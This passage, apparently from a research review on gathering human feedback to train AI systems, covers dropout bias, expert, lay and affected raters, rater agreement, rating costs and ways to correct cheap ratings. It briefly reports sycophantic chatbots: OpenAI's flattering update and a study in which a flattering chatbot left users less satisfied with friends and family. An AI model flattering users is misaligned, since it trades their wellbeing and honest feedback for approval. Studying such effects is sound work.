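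The researchers tried to correct for the missing people. They used the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning, then added a term based on that estimate to their later calculations. This can adjust for differences that the first survey recorded, but not reliably for what happened afterwards. If two people gave identical answers to the first survey and one then became too unhappy to answer another, the correction can't directly distinguish them.

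A worst-case calculation shows how much dropout could affect a result. Suppose half of those who complete a study answer yes to a question. The true share of yes answers is lowest if everyone who left would have said no, and highest if they would all have said yes.

| Study | Time to last measurement | Share who completed | Possible true share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | 95% | 48% to 52% |
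| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 90% | 45% to 55% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues (chatbot groups) | 3 weeks | 84% | 42% to 58% |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | 37% | 19% to 81% |

The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range shows how much a study depends on assumptions about people it did not hear from. Luettgau and colleagues paid people more per hour for the follow-up than for the first session, and they need few such assumptions. Even if everyone missing from the advice group had ignored the advice and everyone missing from the control group had followed theirs, about 72% of the advice group would have followed it, compared with 62% of the control group.

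In all three trials, the researchers found no significant difference in drop-out between the groups they checked. That is reassuring, but groups can drop out at the same rate for different reasons. Suppose two chatbots each lose 20 of their 100 users before a follow-up survey. The first loses people who found its advice useless, and the second loses people whose problem it solved. The survey results will then make the first chatbot look better than it is and the second look worse.

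A company that surveys only its current customers also misses the people who have left. Of the 439 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. The researchers could include these 108 because they had recruited people through a separate website, but a survey inside the app would have missed them. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start were also the most likely to continue, so they would make up a growing share of the app's remaining users.

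Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are even more selective, because users decide which conversations to rate as well as whether to rate at all. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose during 2025. Claude's behaviour or its users may have changed, but the researchers point out that as models improve, fewer people have simple failures to complain about, so troubling personal conversations could make up a growing share of the ratings without becoming more common.

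## Comparisons of lay, expert and affected raters

Some expert testers were uneasy about OpenAI's sycophantic update while test users approved of it, but one episode isn't enough to tell whether experts usually judge better than users. Researchers have compared experts with lay people more systematically in translation, emotional support and the classification of political texts. Health economists have long compared ill people with healthy people.

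Experts may detect errors that other people miss. People affected by an answer may know more about what matters to them, or may have authority over it even if they know no more than anyone else. These claims need separate evidence. A translator can find every mistake in a leaflet about dialysis without knowing whether it will frighten patients, who can say if it does but may be unable to check the translation.

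### Professional translators and crowd workers

WMT, an annual competition between translation systems, ranks its entries by human ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate leading entries from the 2020 competition. The systems are long out of date, but the study still shows in detail how different raters see the same work.

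Freitag and colleagues had professionals mark errors in translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. Six professionals shared the work for each language pair, and three of them judged each segment, roughly a sentence, with the whole document in view. A major error counted 5 points, a minor one 1 point, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a hopelessly garbled segment 25. These error scores were the standard for comparison. Six other professionals and a group of crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, rated the same translations from 0 to 6. Each language pair had ten competing translations, some of them by people, and the professionals did not know which were which.

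| Translation into German | Crowd workers | Professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 |
| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 0.72 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 |

Crowd workers rated every translation higher than professionals did, especially the worst. The best and worst translations were therefore only 0.46 points apart in the crowd workers' ratings, compared with 1.84 in the professionals', which makes it easier for noise to reverse their order.

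An earlier comparison across 11 languages also found crowd workers more accepting of machine translation than professionals. The explanation given in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) is that people without training may not notice the subtle differences that make one translation more suitable than another, and that they tend to leave a sentence as it is when it is hard to improve.

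Linguists produced the paraphrased translation by rewording an existing human translation as heavily as they could. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation. Crowd workers ranked it fifth, and WMT's own raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues think untrained raters prefer literal translations because those are easy to check against the original.

Ten translations make 45 pairs. The next table shows how many pairs each group ranked in the opposite order from the error scores, based on the published rankings.

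| Raters | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Other professionals | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Crowd workers | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| WMT's own raters | 16 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

WMT had not rated one of the human translations from Chinese. Its raters reversed half of the remaining 36 pairs, as many as expected by chance. But for German, WMT had used a mixture of researchers and translators, and their ratings agreed less with the error scores than the crowd workers' ratings did, so something besides expertise must matter. WMT collected less than half a rating per segment and rated different documents for different systems, while every crowd worker's rating in the new study belonged to a complete set. For Chinese, WMT's raters also compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the original text.

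The error scores are themselves the opinions of professional translators, so other professionals unsurprisingly came close to them. Authorship and automatic scoring software provide evidence from outside the profession. Both groups of professionals placed every human translation above every machine translation in both languages, and in 2020 it was reasonable, though not certain, to assume that the human translations were better. The software's rankings of the machine systems were closer to the professionals' error scores than to WMT's ratings, with an average rank correlation of 0.64 against 0.44 for German and 0.44 against 0.31 for Chinese. That suggests the error scores contained more information, but the software is weak evidence, since its correlation with the error scores fell to 0.12 once the human translations were added to the German ranking.

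In 2018, researchers made the much-publicised claim that machine translation of Chinese news had reached human quality, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated the evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual people untrained in translation. Freitag and colleagues report that in re-examinations of this kind, professionals could tell human from machine translations, but crowd workers could not.

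Professionals also disagreed with each other. The harshest judge of the translations from Chinese gave 1.8 times as many error points as the most lenient. This had little effect on the ranking, because each professional marked all ten translations of the same documents, so a harsh judge was harsh to all of them. On individual segments, the two professional methods had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. A few experts can therefore rank whole systems well but still be unreliable on a single sentence.

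### Dismissive replies that lay raters found supportive

Whether a reply shows empathy is more open to dispute than whether a translation is wrong. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and the other offered support. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and several language models answered the same 21 questions about the conversations, such as how much the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions.

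The sharpest contrast between experts and crowd workers came from a set of 50 conversations studied by Kumar and colleagues. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert judged the response dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the same response validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No expert read a response that way when another expert had called it dismissive.

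About three crowd workers typically judged each conversation, and a single dissenter was enough for it to count towards the 48%, so the figure is not the share of workers who were mistaken. If three workers each had an independent one-in-five chance of misreading a response, at least one would misread it roughly 48% of the time. The selection also favours the experts, because the median of three expert ratings can be dismissive only if at least two experts judged the response dismissive, which leaves at most one to disagree.

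One supporter replied, in effect, that everybody wishes things were different. The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. Of four crowd workers, one read the reply as validating, one as encouraging the person to say more, one as showing understanding, and one as dismissive.

Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay people give credit for good intentions, while experts judge only the words. Averaging the ratings of several crowd workers did not bring them into agreement with the experts' ratings, which is consistent with bias rather than noise. An hour's training did not always produce agreement either. In another set of conversations, trained workers agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with one another about whether a reply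 tried to explore the person's experiences and feelings.

In the 50 conversations, the party with the problem was not human, so nobody could settle the matter by reporting whether they had felt dismissed. The experts' reading is well argued, but the 48% measures only departure from expert opinion.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

When no answer key exists, researchers often report how well raters agree. They usually correct for chance, because raters can often agree by chance when what they are looking for is rare. In Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the three authors, all doctoral students, answered yes-or-no questions about texts from 14 political science studies. On whether a text concerned commercial issues, pairs of them agreed 90% of the time on average. But the answer was seldom yes, so people who nearly always said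 no would have agreed almost as often. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Across the 14 studies, the corrected figure ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for spotting emotive rhetoric. The same coders worked on all of them and were equally qualified for most of the tasks, so much of the variation must come from the questions and the texts.

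Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. If a developer's expert raters disagree about whether an answer is helpful, the reason may be that "helpful" is poorly defined.

Better agreement between raters doesn't prove better judgement. If raters counted a reply as empathic whenever it contained the word "sorry", they would agree almost perfectly, but their ratings would be almost useless as a measure of empathy. Nakamura and colleagues similarly warn that instructing coders to answer "no" in all unclear cases can raise agreement while making the measure less valid.

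Experts who agree with each other may still share a mistake, and they have done less well when their judgments were checked against something other than expert opinion. Experts overrated untested AI research ideas, and McAleese and colleagues' reviewers caught fewer planted bugs than a language model did. These results are a reason not to treat expert opinion as the truth, but experts may still be preferable to lay people, who were not included in either study and might have done even worse.

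### Lay raters and models that match experts

In Kumar and colleagues' study, crowd workers with an hour's training matched the experts on two of the three questions. The agreement scores correct for chance and give more weight to larger disagreements. On whether a reply showed understanding, the crowd workers' agreement with the experts was 0.37, while agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.26 to 0.62. On whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, the crowd workers reached 0.70, and pairs of experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. Warmth is easy to see in a message, and most people have practised recognising it all their lives.

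Language models matched the experts much more often than crowd workers did. Over all 21 questions, the median agreement with the experts was 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and 0.33 for crowd workers, while pairs of experts agreed at 0.58. The comparison with expert pairs slightly favors the model, because Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's rating, but compared the experts with each other individually.

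The model did worst at judging whether a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions. On this task, its agreement with the experts was only 0.17, barely above the crowd workers' 0.12 and well below the experts' agreement with one another, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. A developer who relied on the model's average score would therefore overestimate how well it catches dismissive replies.

In Nakamura and colleagues' study, every model except the oldest agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, the students averaged 0.61 and the models between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 and the models between 0.29 and 0.44. The 165 crowd workers did clearly worse on both sets of tasks, but they had only 20 texts per task, half of which Nakamura and colleagues had chosen because models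 disagreed about them.

The same texts also tended to be hard for both people and models. On the more reliable tasks, models gave the same answer as one student on about 89% of the texts where the other two students agreed, and on about 66% of those where the other two differed. This fits Nakamura and colleagues' view that a model that disagrees with a human label is not necessarily wrong. It would equally fit the possibility that students and models misread texts in the same way, which the design could not detect.

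In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave raters the more exacting task of marking the exact words that were wrong and naming the type of error. Models agreed only moderately with human raters overall, but they made errors at about the same rate as the crowd workers, who had first passed a qualification test. That test may matter as much as pay or job title. Crowd workers who have shown they can do a task are a different group from whoever accepts it first, so a result about one group is weak evidence about the other.

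### Another person's experience

Most of the experts above had no personal stake in what they judged. The case for affected raters is that they have a different kind of knowledge, gained from experience. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) tested how far such knowledge can pass from one person to another.

Women at a university predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute "speed date" with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and read his profile. Others knew only how much another woman, a stranger, had enjoyed meeting him. The women who relied on the stranger's report made predictions closer to how much they later said they had enjoyed the date. In a second experiment, students predicted how they would feel about an unflattering assessment from a fellow student. Those who knew only how someone else had felt about receiving it predicted more accurately than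 those who had read the assessment.

The study measures accuracy against what each person later felt, which is independent of the prediction, so it is more informative about accuracy than most comparisons of raters. It is small, with 25 people in the first experiment and 88 in the second. According to a report on a later National Science Foundation grant, the study was successfully repeated with Korean participants, and people expect a friend's report to be more useful than a stranger's, although the two proved equally useful.

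According to Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), both groups of women wrongly expected the profile and photograph to give better predictions, and afterwards both said they would strongly prefer to have them for their next date. Asking users which information helps them judge would therefore have led a designer to the wrong choice.

Gilbert told Harvard Magazine that the method fails where people's reactions vary widely, as with a question about their favourite number. Suppose a person's enjoyment is the sum of an option's general appeal and a personal element that varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. A stranger's report is then typically off by about 14 points, because both people's personal elements contribute to the error. Averaging ten strangers' reports reduces the error to about 10.5, and adding more strangers cannot bring it below 10.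 Even one stranger's report is therefore more accurate than a person's own forecast if that forecast is usually off by 20 points, but no number of strangers can improve on a forecast that is accurate to within 8.

*The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* develops a fuller model of the same problem and tests it on music and short films. In the model, how much a person gains from consulting others depends on how varied the crowd is, how similar its preferences are to the person's own, and how sharply people distinguish between the options.

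Gilbert's result supports choosing raters who have had an experience over people who are about to have it. The woman going on the date was the affected party, but her own forecast was the less accurate guide. A developer who recruits patients to rate medical advice should therefore ask whether they have lived with the treatment or are still waiting for it.

Knowing the affected person well does not reliably substitute for experience. *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads* asked people to estimate how much another person valued various things. People who knew each other better made more accurate estimates about lifestyle, but not about health.

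### Patients' and the public's valuations of illness

To compare treatments for different diseases, health economists put a number on what it is like to be ill, usually with full health at 1 and death at 0. They multiply this number by years of life to get quality-adjusted life-years. One method for finding the number is the time trade-off, in which someone who thinks ten years with a condition are worth the same as eight years in full health values the condition at 0.8. Economists can ask patients or members of the public who imagine having the condition, and the two groups often answer differently.

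*Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) includes a meta-analysis, done with Anne Stiggelbout, of 30 studies that asked both patients and members of the public to value health states. Patients gave higher values, by 0.20 standard deviations on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.05 in time trade-offs (interval 0.01 to 0.08) and 0.04 when people marked a point on a line. There was no detectable difference when people chose between living with a condition and gambling on a cure that might kill them.

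An earlier meta-analysis found no significant gap (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*). Peeters had more studies, and argues that the earlier analysis may have gone wrong by treating several results from the same participants as if they were independent.

Even a difference of 0.05 between public and patient ratings can matter. If the public values a condition at 0.60 and patients value it at 0.65, curing it for ten years gains 4 quality-adjusted life-years by the public's values and 3.5 by the patients'. Keeping someone alive with it for ten years gains 6 by the public's values and 6.5 by the patients'. Using patients' ratings therefore makes cures look less valuable and life-saving treatment more valuable, so patients' groups that campaign for their use might not like all the results.

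The size of the gap depends on what patients are rating. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations when patients and the public valued the same written description, and 0.67 when patients valued their own health. However, only six of the 40 comparisons were of the second kind, and the contrast is not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations* (Wilson, Hansen and colleagues, 2014) calls higher valuations of one's own health a near-universal finding.

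The gap may also depend on who the non-patients are. Patients' values were 0.27 standard deviations higher than those of members of the public, but on average no different from those of professionals and proxies for patients. Peeters suggests that these raters had learned from their contact with patients. If so, experts and affected people can reach the same answer in different ways. However, the contrast was clear only for ratings marked on a line, and it too weakens under the stricter correction.

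### Better judges or a changed standard

The higher ratings do not show that patients are more accurate. *Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review, found 82 articles with arguments about whose valuations to use, and sorted the arguments into 16 themes favouring patients and 19 favouring the public. The disagreement has lasted because the gap in ratings has several possible causes, not all of which favour the same side.

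*Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, gives three possible reasons why patients and healthy people rate the same condition differently. Patients may understand a description of the condition better because they know things about living with it that the description leaves out. They may use the scale differently, so that a patient's 0.7 doesn't mean the same as a healthy person's 0.7. Or they may take into account that people adapt to the condition, which healthy people typically do not consider.

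If patients and the public rate a condition differently because patients understand it better, patients are the better judges. If the two groups are using the rating scale differently, neither is the better judge and the gap is partly an illusion. Adaptation is harder to interpret. If a man who loses the use of his legs is miserable for a year and then enjoys his life again, the public's low rating is a poor forecast of his tenth year. But he may also have given up ambitions that he still thinks were worth having, in which case his contentment doesn't show that he lost little. Philosophers who define a person's good by their informed desires face the same problem, since the information may change the desires.

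If patients value their condition more highly than the public does because they have got used to it, the gap should widen the longer they have been ill. *Patient versus general population health state valuations* tested this in people with low back pain. Their values were 0.098 higher than the public's, a larger gap than the average in Peeters's meta-analysis, but the gap did not grow systematically with the duration of the pain. This is evidence against slow adaptation, at least for back pain, although patients might have adapted mostly in the first weeks.

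Mental illness seems to reverse the pattern. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* cites evidence that people who have experienced mental health problems give them lower values than the public does, because they attach more weight to mental than to physical impairments. These people were rating hypothetical conditions, not their own health. If the evidence is right, healthy people underestimate the severity of some illnesses and overestimate that of others, so no fixed adjustment to the public's ratings would correct both errors.

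Some of the gap may come from how the questions are asked. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that measurement methods produce most of it. They set up an experiment to test the hypothesis that patients and healthy people would answer more alike when the method had a firmer basis in measurement theory. The studies that used gambles found no difference, which also shows that the method matters.

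Who should decide is a separate question from who rates health most accurately. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* reports the argument for using the public's ratings, that taxpayers pay for the care and should have a say in how it is shared out. It also mentions that patients may understate their own health if they expect to benefit from doing so. One could accept that patients know best what an illness is like and still want the public to decide how much to spend on it. One could also give patients the last word on their own treatment while thinking that they misjudge their condition.

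### The person a reply was written for

In one of Kumar and colleagues' four sets of conversations, people who had described a problem rated how understood or cared for the reply made them feel. Lay crowd workers and experts estimated this from the text. The median agreement with the ratings of the people who had described the problem was 0.33 for crowd workers and 0.11 for experts.

On the questions in this set, pairs of experts agreed with one another at between 0.39 and 0.81. They shared a view of the replies, but it had little to do with how the recipients said they felt. The crowd workers were the poor judges when judged against the experts' opinion, but most of the questions literally asked about the recipients' feelings, and by that standard the experts were the poor judges.

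The crowd workers' advantage may come partly from generous ratings. The agreement measure penalises differences in overall level, so two groups that both rate high will seem to agree better even if they have no special insight into one another. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both groups may have inflated their ratings out of politeness. Comparing how each group ranked the replies would have removed the effect of differences in level.

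Kumar and colleagues say that people wrote the replies in this set, so the result applies to chatbots only by analogy. They add that support-seekers in the dataset often preferred AI-written replies to human ones.

Recipients are the best judges of whether they felt understood, but they are much less reliable judges of how that feeling affects them later. Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering chatbot made people feel understood, yet its users ended up slightly less satisfied with their friends and family than users of the neutral one. An expert who finds a warm reply unhelpful may be predicting such effects, but the empathy study did not follow anyone for long enough to find out.

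Each support-seeker was the only person in their position, so there was no disagreement to resolve, but members of larger affected groups do disagree. The studies in Peeters's meta-analysis report averages, and their results varied between studies by much more than chance would explain. Kumar and colleagues used the median of three experts' ratings. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range to show the disagreement. Suppose wheelchair users read 100 chatbot answers and agree that 20 are patronising and 50 are not, but split over the other 30. The share of patronising answers is then between 20% and 50%, and more ratings will not narrow that range if the users simply differ.

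Training on their choices would hide such a split. If 60% of wheelchair users prefer one reply and 40% find it insulting and prefer another, the reward model scores the first about 0.41 higher. With a penalty of 0.1 for moving away from the starting model, the formula from the first section multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by nearly 58. A model that gave the two replies equally often before training would then give the favoured one 98% of the time, including to the 40% who find it insulting.

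## What each condition costs when feedback is collected for training

A developer who concludes that experts, patients or long-term users give better ratings still has to pay them, wait for their answers and persuade enough of them to reply. Liang and colleagues paid each participant in their shopping experiment $1.10 for about five minutes, or $13.47 an hour. Si and colleagues paid experts $50 for each review of a finished research paper. The average review took 52.5 minutes, so the experts earned about $57 an hour. An expert review cost 45 times as much as a shopper's session because the hourly pay was about four times higher and judging a paper and its code took nearly 11 times as long.

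METR paid its programmers $150 an hour in its first trial and $50 an hour in its second. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives illustrative costs of $5 per human judgement and $50,000 per round, which implies 10,000 judgements a round. None of these amounts is what an AI company pays for training data, and they leave out the cost of recruiting participants and checking their work. Liang and colleagues, for instance, read every participant's written explanation and discarded the data of anyone who had not given a reasonable one.

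The table sets the known figures beside the other costs. A dash marks a figure that the studies don't supply.

| Condition | Money per rating | Rater's time | Delay | Tasks covered | Drop-out | Privacy and exposure to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | $1.10 | 5 minutes | None | Nearly all | — | Raters see only their own conversation |
| More information | — | 6 minutes per summary, 9 per debate | None | Those with a source or a capable critic | — | Raters may read confidential sources |
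| Later rating, with the outcome looked up or simulated | Included in the $1.10 | Included in the 5 minutes | Minutes | Those with an outcome to look up or simulate | — | Low, since nobody lives with the outcome |
| Real use of research ideas | About $2,870 per idea | 103 hours, plus reviews | Up to 3 months | Ideas that one person can carry out | 35% | Wasted work |
| Real use of personal advice | — | — | 2–3 weeks | 76% of people followed the advice | 5% | Bad advice can do harm |
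| Real use of companion chatbots | — | — | 12 months | — | 63% | As above, for longer |
| Options side by side | — | Up to 20 minutes per pair of programs | None | Those with two answers to compare | — | As for an immediate rating |
| Expert raters | $50 | 52.5 minutes | — | Those in an expert's field | — | Experts may read strangers' conversations |
| Affected raters | — | — | — | Those with an identifiable affected group | — | Raters may have to disclose an illness |

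The times for informed raters come from Saunders and colleagues (summaries) and Khan and colleagues (debates). The 20-minute figure is the limit McAleese and colleagues set for a pair of programs. The figures for personal advice come from Luettgau and colleagues, and those for companion chatbots come from Zhang and colleagues.

Hindsight cost almost nothing in the shopping experiment because the researchers could look up the outcome in a specification table. When nobody knows the outcome, someone has to produce it, and producing outcomes accounts for nearly all the expense in the case of the research ideas.

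Follow-up ratings also require users to give up some privacy. To match a rating given in March to a conversation from January, the developer has to keep the conversation and a way to reach the user.

### When a dearer rating is worth buying

The mean squared error of an average of n ratings is the squared bias plus the variance of a single rating divided by n. Bias here means error in the estimated difference between two options.

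In an invented example, an immediate rating costs $1 and has a bias of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A follow-up rating a few weeks later costs $20 and has a bias of 0.1. Its standard deviation is higher, at 1.5, because more happens to people in a few weeks than in one conversation.

| Budget | Immediate ratings | Their error | Follow-up ratings | Their error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.46 |
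| $1,000 | 1,000 | 0.251 | 50 | 0.055 |
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 500 | 0.015 |

With $100, five follow-up ratings are too few to average out the scatter. With $10,000, the immediate ratings are hardly more accurate than before, because the squared bias of 0.25 remains. The two kinds of rating are equally good at a budget of

(20 × 1.5² − 1 × 1²) / (0.5² − 0.1²) = 44 / 0.24 ≈ $183.

The numerator multiplies each price by the variance of that rating, and the denominator is the difference between the squared biases. The result depends heavily on the bias of the immediate rating, which is usually the hardest of these numbers to determine. If that bias were 0.2, the follow-up rating would become the better buy only at about $1,470. If it were 0.1, equal to the follow-up rating's bias, the follow-up rating would never become the better buy.

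A developer who only needs to pick the better option may want to switch to follow-up ratings sooner. Suppose option A is truly better by 0.3 and both kinds of rating are biased towards option B. With $100, B would rank first about 98% of the time with immediate ratings, while A would rank first about 62% of the time with the five follow-up ratings, despite their larger mean squared error. If A were better by a full point, it would rank first almost every time with immediate ratings and about 91% of the time with follow-up ratings. The more expensive rating is most useful when the cheaper one's bias is larger than the difference between the options.

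The $183 applies to a single comparison, and spending that much on each of 10,000 comparisons would cost $1.83 million. But a reward model can pool ratings of similar answers. If raters overrate flattery by about the same amount on every topic, all comparisons that involve flattery share one budget, and even a small project immediately exceeds $183. If the bias differs by topic, each topic needs its own budget.

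### Correcting many cheap ratings with a few costly ones

A developer can also collect both kinds of rating. In double sampling, a method from survey statistics, researchers take a cheap measurement of everyone and an expensive one of a random subset, then use the subset to correct the cheap measurements. Suppose 2,000 people give an immediate rating and 400 of them, chosen at random, also give a follow-up rating. If the follow-up ratings average 0.4 lower than the same people's immediate ratings, the researcher subtracts 0.4 from the average of all 2,000 immediate ratings.

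Prediction-powered inference does this using a computer model's predictions as the cheap measurement. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of studies that use it to evaluate AI systems, with a language model as the cheap judge and people as the expensive judges.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out what share of items should get the costly rating. Let V be the variance of the costly ratings and D the average squared difference between the cheap and the costly rating of the same item. The best share is

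√[(cheap price / costly price) × D / (V − D)].

In the invented example, V is 1.5² = 2.25. If D is 1, the best share is √(1/20 × 1/1.25) = 0.2, so one person in five should give a follow-up rating. $10,000 then buys the 2,000 immediate and 400 follow-up ratings described above. Getting an equally steady average from follow-up ratings alone would cost $14,400. For budgets below about $126, immediate ratings alone have the smallest error.

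At these prices, the cheap ratings are worth collecting only if D is below about 95% of V, or 2.14. The correction relies on the costly follow-up ratings and can't remove their bias of 0.1, so with $10,000 the total error falls only from 0.0145 to 0.0131.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on comparisons between two chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They needed about 40% of the budget that costly ratings alone would have required to estimate GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of 5 percentage points. But the costly rater was a language model, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to imitate it. The method also helped on a question-answering task with human labels.

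The prospects are worse when the model being evaluated is as good as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) derived a limit for this case in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. As *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) summarises it, a judge that is only as accurate as the model it judges can at best halve the number of costly labels. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice. Developers of the newest models are likely to face this limit because they have no better model to use as a judge.

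Double sampling assumes that the people who give the costly rating are a random sample. If the most disappointed of the 400 don't reply, the average drop will look smaller than 0.4, and nothing in the remaining replies will reveal the mistake.

Subtracting 0.4 from every score corrects a chatbot's average but doesn't help train a reward model, which depends only on the differences between answers' scores. The developer has to learn which kinds of answer the cheap raters overrate, and that takes many more of the expensive ratings than correcting one average does.

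Guessing the pattern instead can make judgments less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges that favour long answers. It helped where the people who set the standard did not share that preference. But in a collection of machine-written summaries, people's scores rose with length (correlation 0.79), and the correction cut the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 0.52 to 0.43. The summaries covered only 20 articles, but a larger set of answers ranked by GPT-4 gave a similar result.

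*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple sample of human evaluations and using the cheap automatic scores to organise it, for example by taking some answers from each range of scores. Any further correction should be added only if it is worth the full cost of the evaluation.

### Early signs of late outcomes

Some outcomes take so long that even a small sample would arrive too late. A developer may instead measure an earlier result that predicts the outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early results into one prediction of the late outcome. It uses an experiment that recorded only the early results, together with older records that link such results to the late outcome.

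Suppose, with invented figures, that in older records the graduation rate is 0.2 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If an experiment with smaller classes raises both scores by 5 points, the predicted effect on graduation is 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first year and a half, using records from three other sites. The predicted effect on employment was close to the measured nine-year effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller. A prediction can vary less than the real outcome because it leaves out later changes unrelated to the programme.

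The method needs a treatment that people received more or less at random. It also relies on two assumptions that are harder to meet. The first, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early results. Smaller classes may break this assumption by improving social skills that raise earnings but don't show up in test scores. The second, comparability, is that the early results predict the late outcome equally well in the experiment and in the older records.

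A chatbot developer might use star ratings and return visits as early results. If the chatbot makes people less satisfied with their friends without changing their ratings or return visits, surrogacy fails and the index doesn't capture the harm.

Online platforms have long faced this problem because they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them thought short-run and long-run effects seldom point in opposite directions. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time.

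The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook stopped filtering clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but overtook the comparison group's within three months.

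The case of a flattering chatbot is closer to clickbait than to a typical Netflix test, so the 95% figure offers little reassurance to a developer worried about sycophancy. The platforms' long-term outcome is also continued use, which is a poor measure of whether people benefit.

Early results are more useful for predicting long-term outcomes than as targets to maximise. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index gave estimates after the first month that were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue. A policy that maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the status quo.

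The experts at the workshop preferred to learn such predictions from past experiments rather than from ordinary records. In ordinary records, people who use a service heavily now also use it heavily later for reasons such as having more free time. Few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn predictions this way, but even a few experiments let a developer check whether an index works.

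### Simulated outcomes

Simulation avoids most of the wait. Liang and colleagues needed a little over two days of computing to generate 11,000 choices between simulated shops, 10,000 of them for training. Paying people $1.10 per choice would have cost about $12,000.

The simulator has to be independent of what the chatbot said, and it also has to include the consequences that matter. This is easy when the user is choosing a television from a specification table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture outcomes that unfold over many stages, and that the same outcome may be worth more to one user than to another. A simulator also omits anything its designers didn't think of. To detect the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found, a simulator would have had to model how people feel about their friends after three weeks of flattery.

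Developers could check a simulator by collecting real outcomes for a small random sample of the simulated cases. This is double sampling again, with the simulation as the easier measurement, and waiting for the real outcomes brings back some of the delay.

### Sending selected answers to experts

Experts cost less if they see only the questions that other judges are less sure about. Khan and colleagues' debate judges had a 6% error rate on the 65% of questions they were most confident about. A developer could keep those judgements and send the other 35% of questions to experts. If a debate judgement cost $1 and an expert judgement cost $20 (both invented prices), the average cost would be $8 a question, compared with $20 if experts judged every question. Even if the experts never made a mistake, nearly 4% of all the questions would still have a wrong answer, because nobody would recheck the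 debate judges' confident errors.

Angelopoulos and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't completely ignore any group of answers. An answer's chance of getting the costly rating is proportional to the cheap rater's expected error on it, so doubling the expected error from one point to two doubles the chance. Above a certain level of expected error, every answer gets the costly rating. The calculation then gives more weight to corrections from answers that were less likely to be chosen, so a correction counts ten times if the answer had a one in ten chance.

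The rule works well when the cheap rater's expected error is known and varies a lot between answers. In most of the team's tests on real data, it did only slightly better than choosing answers at random, partly because the cheap models estimated their own errors poorly. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) estimates such errors differently, using earlier surveys to predict which new questions a language model will answer badly.

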